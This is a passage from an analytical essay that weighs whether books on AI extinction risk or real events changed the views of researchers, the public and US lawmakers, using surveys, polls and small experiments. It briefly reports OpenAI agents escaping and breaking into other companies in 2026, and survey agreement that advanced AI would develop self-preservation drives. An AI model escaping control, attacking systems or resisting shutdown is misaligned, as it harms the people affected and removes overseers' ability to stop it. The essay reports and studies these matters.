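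They avoided Bostrom's word "superintelligence". Their central concept is "prepotent" AI, which is roughly AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. They argue that an AI could cause extinction without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a person. This gives them a technical reason for the new word, which also lets them avoid arguing about whether superintelligence is possible.

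Work on AI safety problems seems to have spread without the talk of extinction, which most papers on AI safety probably never mention. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, nearly 3% of the total and almost 500 a year. Jehn and colleagues found only a little over 150 documents from 2023 that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk, and many of those were about pandemics or the climate. The comparison is rough because Jehn and colleagues could not search the full text of every document, and Roytburg and Miller's keywords may have caught work on reliability with no connection to the books. Safety engineering predates both Bostrom and MIRI, and *AI Safety for Everyone* also cites research on aviation and hospitals.

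Researchers who did not mention extinction in their papers may still have worried about it. Critch and Krueger wrote for colleagues who already had some interest in preventing extinction, and they knew of a large amount of thinking on the subject, much of it informal. A researcher who feared extinction but wanted a paper accepted at a good conference had good reason to write about the cleaning robot instead.

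More recently, the books' vocabulary has returned to technical papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a technical paper whose lead author is the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, cites *Superintelligence*. Nine years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had thought it wise to leave superintelligent agents out of their argument. Bostrom's book had been out for more than a decade by 2025, so the change is more likely due to much better AI than to the book.

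### What researchers said when asked

Surveys can reach researchers who never write about the danger. The polls by Müller and Bostrom and by Etzioni were both small. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, later ran three surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Like Müller and Bostrom, it asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

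| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Respondents who gave extinction-level outcomes at least 10% | Respondents who wanted safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38–51%, depending on the question | About 70% |

The median answer stayed at 5% for seven years, while Russell published *Human Compatible*, Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, and newspapers extensively covered AI and the people who fear it. If these books made researchers more afraid of extinction, the effect was too small to change the median. The surveys can't be used to test the effect of *Superintelligence* in the same way, because the first survey came two years after the book. Each survey also questioned different people, and the conferences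 grew enormously between surveys.

Forecasts of when AI would arrive changed much more. In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by 2061. The 2022 survey put the date at about 2060, and the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, put it at 2047. It seems that new books alone hardly changed researchers' minds, but that seeing a new system changed them quickly.

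The last column is more encouraging for the safety field. The share of respondents who thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks rose from 48% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain the rise. Russell's and Christian's books came out during those six years and may have helped, but earlier language models and the technical papers that followed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have helped too. The question also measures the field's standing only indirectly, because someone can want more safety research and think little of the people now doing it.

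The figures on extinction are less reliable than they look. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate in mind, and the wording of the question affected their answers. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than those who did.

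### Whether the experts know the arguments

AI Impacts asked researchers what they expect, and a smaller survey measured how well researchers know the ideas in the books. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

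| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. But his results show that 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it.

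Even so, the figures are low for an idea at the centre of the best-known book on the subject. Bostrom also discusses coherent extrapolated volition there, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A careful reader would probably remember at least the central idea, so it seems likely that most of these experts had not read the book closely. Some may have read it and forgotten, though, and researchers don't know all of their own field's vocabulary either, as 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

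Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Few of the popular books on either side represent that combination of views.

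Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, a good popular book should help reduce that scepticism.

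His evidence for this is thin. The 15% is about four people out of 26. The survey also included about eight professional safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs and strongly rejected the statement about turning AI off. If all eight were among the 26 and none of them agreed, the figure for everyone else who knew the term would be about 22%. With so few people, chance alone could produce the remaining gap. He also found a real but weak link between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

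A stronger correlation would still not show that reading causes concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Others may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from friends or colleagues in the field. Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored Field's email. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic using his reasoning could conclude that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works, with about equal support from the data.

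Field ran an experiment in which he randomly gave each participant one of four short readings: a piece by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and the rise was about the same for the alarming readings as for the magazine article.

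Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read only a short passage, not a whole book. Still, the study is one of the few controlled tests of popular authors' arguments on AI experts, and the readings changed few minds. Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four. One complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

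That complaint matches what Vael Gates heard in interviews with about a hundred AI researchers in 2022. According to Field, Gates found that they preferred material written by and for machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. Of the well-known warning books, Russell's comes closest to this, but he wrote it for readers with no technical training.

### How people came to work on safety

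A book that persuaded a few talented people to change careers could matter a great deal without changing the average opinion. The two examples in Oxford's case study are weak evidence of this, because one reader of *Superintelligence* only wanted to change fields, and Brundage was already writing about the future of AI when he reviewed the book.

Dario Amodei gives a fuller account of how he became interested, which began with his work on speech recognition rather than with a book. He told Conn he had noticed that a system could be almost as good as a person on clear American speech and then fail badly on an accent or a noisy recording. At Google he saw the aftermath of a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and worried about what would happen when such systems controlled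 physical things. He mentions Bostrom and Yudkowsky only later, when explaining how he came to write the paper.

Amodei's account is believable, but he gave it just after publishing a paper that asked machine learning researchers to take safety seriously without worrying about superintelligence. Citing faulty speech recognition suited that message better than citing a philosopher's book. He also knew people in the safety movement by then, and his reading may have influenced him more than he said or realized.

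*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* offers another explanation of how the field sustains itself, describing a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, shared research and prize competitions. A newcomer might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum to argue about it, get career advice there and end up with a job. If asked later what had recruited her, she could truthfully name the book, the forum or the adviser. Finding out how much the book mattered would also require asking readers who didn't change careers, and they have little reason to write about its effect on them.

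Technical papers also attract people to the field. Soon after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Amodei said that a number of newcomers and established researchers had told him they wanted to work on its topics. They were responding to its list of experiments they could start right away, which no popular book had given them.

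## Whether books or events moved the public, the press and lawmakers

Even a bestseller has too few readers to move a national poll, so the warning books could have changed public opinion only through the journalists, officials and friends who passed on their argument. The rival explanation is that all these people were reacting to events, and that the books coincided with their worry but did little to cause it. On this view, they began to worry when ChatGPT arrived, and worried again when AI agents broke into real companies and the staff of AI companies said publicly that their work might kill everyone.

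### One question, asked since 2023

Testing whether books or events moved the public requires a poll that repeats the same wording, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The most useful series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put this question to 20,810 adults just after the open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and YouGov (2023) put it to about 2,000 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two results from the months before IABIED, and YouGov (2026) gives one from the following spring. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures, with liberals and conservatives reported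 separately.

No one seems to have published a count of news stories about AI and extinction that covers the same dates, so the table uses rougher signs of attention. These come from Gioino's *After a decade of failed bills and resignations, Washington discovers it cares* (2026), MIRI, an interviewer's introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and a view count reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026).

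| Date | Book or event | Sign of attention | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | A long New Yorker profile the next year | No result |
| April 2023 | ChatGPT four months earlier, the pause letter just before | Geoffrey Hinton becomes one of the most quoted people in tech after leaving Google in May | 46% |
| November 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | – | 43% |
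| Late 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March and June 2025 | – | – | 37%, then 43% |
| September 2025 | IABIED | The authors' interviews get millions of views | No result |
| March–April 2026 | – | An interviewer asks why people stopped talking about the subject | 45% |
| September 2026 | Agent attacks that summer, then Jacob Coxon's resignation | Coxon's post gets 169 million views | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

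IABIED had no visible effect on these figures. Concern about extinction was 43% eleven weeks before the book came out and 45% six months after. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of three or four points to a rise of seven or eight. The biggest increase had already happened that spring, when other worries about AI also grew. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 40% to 47%, and the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. In April 2026 those figures were 46% and 63%, almost the same as before the book. The rise in fear of extinction seems to have been part of a wider turn against AI among Americans.

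For six years, YouGov had tracked the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that this share jumped ten points in the year after ChatGPT's release, when senior AI researchers also signed a public statement about extinction. Russell and Christian had both published their books earlier in those six years, when the share was steadier.

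But the events explanation doesn't fit the American figures well either. AI products kept improving through 2023 and 2024 while concern fell from 46% to 36%. Perhaps people relaxed as they got used to chatbots, though in 2023 YouGov found that frequent users of AI were more likely than people who never used it to fear it would end humanity (63% to 37%). Neither explanation accounts for the split between liberals and conservatives. In 2023 they were about equally concerned, at 42% and 45%, and since then only liberals' level of concern has changed. Both groups could read the same news, and the celebrities who endorsed IABIED ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, so party politics is a likelier cause.

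None of this tests *Superintelligence*, which came out almost nine years before the first of these polls.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Coxon's post on X had more than 100 million views within days. Far more people came across the warning this way than by watching Soares or Yudkowsky for an hour. But X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so most of those people did not read an argument, whereas many of Soares's and Yudkowsky's viewers followed one.

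Reporters also described the source of the warning differently. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a national story on the website of a television station in Norfolk, Virginia, Brown (2026) attributed the claim that AI could kill everyone to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". Authors had been making that claim for more than a decade, but it became local news when AI company employees made it.

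Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the resignation. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a poll for Politico, and at the end of the month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned. That is much higher than YouGov's 45% in April, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. Quinnipiac asked about the chance that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone can be concerned about that without being concerned that AI *will* end the human race. "Terrified" is also a strong word for these answers. In The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", and only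 38% of Quinnipiac's were very concerned.

A majority had said much the same thing well before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov and Yahoo News that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That was a month after IABIED came out, but much of this concern predated the book. In 2023, 44% had already told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. AI ranked seventh of nine possible causes, far behind nuclear weapons at 70%, and a quarter of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

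Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March 2026 poll, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from the spring. The alarm may have affected belief in extinction more than answers to this question, since a person can worry about human extinction and still like using a chatbot. But the polls so far are much clearer evidence that people heard about the danger in September than that they changed their minds about it.

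Most Americans also want less than Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they want to slow AI development, not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for its pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. These answers put the public nearer to the incrementalists than to IABIED, although 30% is a lot of support for a halt.

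### The quiet spring before it

In December 2025 MIRI told potential donors that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now "routinely" mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. On 24 March 2026, the interviewer introducing Soares in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described almost the opposite. The interviewer said that experts had warned of extinction a few years before, but then "we moved on" and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties, and presented Soares as the exception.

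Both claims are impressions, and both speakers had a reason to make them. MIRI was asking for money and wanted to show that the book had worked, while the interviewer could make a better introduction for an unusual guest by saying that everyone else had gone quiet. They may also be describing different things, since newspapers can mention superintelligence in passing every week without people talking about it. If the interviewer was even roughly right, though, a bestselling book and its publicity campaign had not kept the subject in general conversation for six months.

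YouGov's spring poll began a week after that interview appeared. It found 45% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, about as many as in April 2023, when the pause letter was in the news. People had apparently stopped talking about extinction but still worried about it. SmarterArticles noticed the same thing in the Yahoo poll, where most people thought AI would probably destroy humanity and 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

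The polls are also a poor guide to politics. One commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* suspected that YouGov's wording biases the answers. Another pointed to a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet Europe's green parties had not seen a surge in support.

### Four warnings that Congress ignored

By Gioino's count, Coxon was at least the fifth insider in about three years to warn that the industry was moving too fast. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his colleague Ilya Sutskever left the same month. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", but none of these departures led to a bill.

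Members of Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017, but it did not pass. In 2020 Congress passed a law that funded AI research and training but did not regulate AI. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Altman asked a Senate committee to license his industry, and Senator Schumer held nine closed forums, the first of which drew more than 60 senators. Of the 108 guests, 44 came from industry. Schumer's group published a roadmap the following spring, but no law followed. The only concrete result of 2023 was an order from Biden, in effect for 14 months, that required the largest developers to share their safety test results with the government.

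So an insider's warning is not enough on its own. Sharma resigned from Anthropic, Coxon's company, five months after IABIED came out, and Congress did nothing despite his strong warning. His case counts against the argument that IABIED made the difference because Hinton, Leike and Sutskever spoke before it had prepared people to listen and Coxon spoke after. Between the two resignations, OpenAI agents escaped and attacked other companies, and when Coxon resigned, senior colleagues still at Anthropic said he was right. Those two differences explain the response to Coxon better than the books do. Coxon's wording may also have mattered, since "kill us all" is easier to repeat than "in peril".

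In a discussion of a poll for The Argument, one speaker made a comparison with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Another speaker worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way. On this account, events can make people act on a belief they already hold, which leaves open where they got it.

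### What the books may have prepared

The better argument for the books' influence is that they gave people a way to interpret events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a reporter could have treated it as an ordinary security failure. The books had already offered another explanation, instrumental convergence, and someone who had read about it in 2014 or 2025 had a reason to see the attack as the start of a larger problem.

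Films could have had some of this influence. A commenter in *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, and asks how many ideas in IABIED those films had not already covered. They probably covered the basic idea of machines that turn on people, and they reached far more people than any of these books. But the films don't explain why well-meaning engineers might build such a machine by accident, or give a congressional aide anything to use when drafting on a short deadline.

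MIRI put a draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out, followed it with a draft international agreement, and told donors it wanted to turn this work into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that, in the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and "ban superintelligence altogether". This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but the proposed pause is also close to what the pause letter had asked for in 2023. Solender doesn't mention the book, and Sanders may have taken the idea from the book, the letter, or neither.

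People matter here as much as documents. Soares was available to interviewers in September 2026 because he had spent a year promoting IABIED, and Coxon had asked his advice before resigning. Hubinger's warning carried weight because of his job at Anthropic, but years earlier he had been a researcher at MIRI, working alongside Yudkowsky and Soares. This is good evidence that MIRI helped to produce a spokesman, but much weaker evidence that its book had an effect, since the book came out long after he had left.

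*Today might be my last birthday*, a post by a campaigner against superintelligence, says that the campaigner used to think governments were not worth approaching but now finds that some officials will listen. The post credits the 2023 statement by leading scientists, Hinton's Nobel Prize and the endorsements that IABIED received from important people, but not the book's argument. A retired general's endorsement may help a campaigner get a meeting with an official who never reads the book. The campaigner wants to believe that the work is succeeding, but has no particular reason to prefer this explanation to another.

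### What lawmakers took from it

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that "various" members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI gave no names or number, and politicians often tell visitors that their work has been valuable. Still, some members probably did say it, and there is some similar public evidence. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in January 2026, so he presumably did not expect it to embarrass him. The Washington Post has also described years of groundwork by activists, which supports the slower explanation. But such groundwork includes meetings, letters and draft laws as well as books, so it does not show how much of the credit belongs to books.

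Coxon's resignation drew a much larger response from Congress. MIRI had claimed private conversations with an unstated number of members. Within three days of the resignation, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, publicly called for urgent action, and many were competing to make the same call eight weeks before an election. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill with a Republican co-sponsor to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

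Republican leaders gave no sign that they thought action was urgent, and the House had only four more days in session before the vote. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Measured by laws passed, neither the books nor the events have yet moved Congress very far.

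### An hour with Nate Soares

None of this shows whether the books' argument persuades people who hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to find out at a Harvard book talk that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35, and then took audience questions. Before and after the event, people filled in the same anonymous survey, which asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

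The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which sounds more dramatic but only means that enough people crossed one line. Of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. Those who knew least moved most:

| Had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
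|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares correctly calculate that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the overall rise, but other explanations are a bigger worry. The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptic, or with anyone who asked them to think about extinction. They may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to a speaker who had come to warn them. The two men who ran the event also wrote the paper, and one of them was promoting his book. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the results, and the fall among experts comes from two people. The audience had also chosen to spend a weekday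 evening at a talk about human extinction, and gave an average risk of 50% before Soares spoke.

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems. The largest relevant ones are Hoes and Gilardi's, in which five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about 6% of the scale. The Harvard audience shifted by nearly 7% of its own scale. The questions and the people were too different for a strict comparison, but an hour with one of the book's authors does not seem to have had a dramatically larger effect than five headlines. In Field's much smaller experiment on AI experts, the alarming readings made no detectable difference. There seems to be no published randomised test of IABIED itself, or of a blunt version of its argument against a cautious one, which is what the incrementalists and MIRI most need to settle their disagreement.

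### What readers say changed their minds

Readers can at least describe what moved them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in social science and national security, who at first found the idea of extinction far-fetched and suspiciously convenient for AI executives. The book "moved me towards worrying" but "definitely did not convince me". The reviewer thought the book's authors were plainly sincere, and that their argument could not be a sales pitch because they wanted something that would cost the companies money. The factual passages about strange behaviour in real AI systems also helped, but the parables got in the way.

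This reviewer's main objection was that an AI with many goals might not pursue any of them without limit. The reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the back yard but doesn't spray, because the spray would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. A superintelligence with several goals might face similar trade-offs. The mosquitoes survive only because the reviewer likes the other insects, however, so the analogy offers people little reassurance. The reviewer also brought up the Baruch Plan, which the book leaves out. This 1940s United States proposal would have put atomic energy under international control, and it failed in conditions the reviewer considers more favourable than today's.

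A Spanish reader who wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* finished "not persuaded, but grateful". He now takes the risk more seriously and mentions a figure of about one in five, which he rightly calls absurdly high. He remained unpersuaded because he doubted the authors' standing. They don't build or test modern AI systems, and he thought they cited experts who agreed with them but dismissed the whole field as reckless when experts disagreed.

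*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how an event affected its writer more than a book had. The writer found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but did not feel that they were real, later drifted towards more moderate views, and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by IABIED. The risk felt real only after "the swarm", apparently the escaped agents of 2026. This is some evidence that events move people more than books do, but the writer had been reading the argument for four years by then and knew what the swarm was supposed to mean.

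All three were already reading forums popular with Yudkowsky's admirers, or blogs close to those forums. A casual reader who bought IABIED and forgot about it is unlikely to have posted a review there.

### Belief without trust

The polls on extinction measure belief in the risk but not trust in AI safety researchers. When pollsters do ask about trust, they usually ask about other groups. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, almost exactly the share who are concerned about human survival. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an academic study of a 2023 survey, separates trust from perceived risk more carefully than most. It covers trust in AI companies, the government and AI itself, but not in safety researchers.

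The Quinnipiac result at least shows that people can accept a warning without trusting the executives who repeat it. No pollster seems to have asked what they think of someone like Hubinger, a safety researcher who works for one of those executives. A respondent who distrusts Anthropic might trust him more because he criticizes the company or less because it pays him.

Without polls, the evidence on standing is a handful of remarks. Ian Bremmer, a well-known political scientist, replied to Coxon that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact been at Anthropic for four months, and had spent three years on this kind of research there and at OpenAI. The reply shows how quickly an argument about AI can turn to the speaker's experience, and a researcher who resigns in protest is as open to that challenge as an author who never worked at a laboratory.

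The senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The incrementalists had feared this reaction. Yet the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported the proposed select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to learn the subject.
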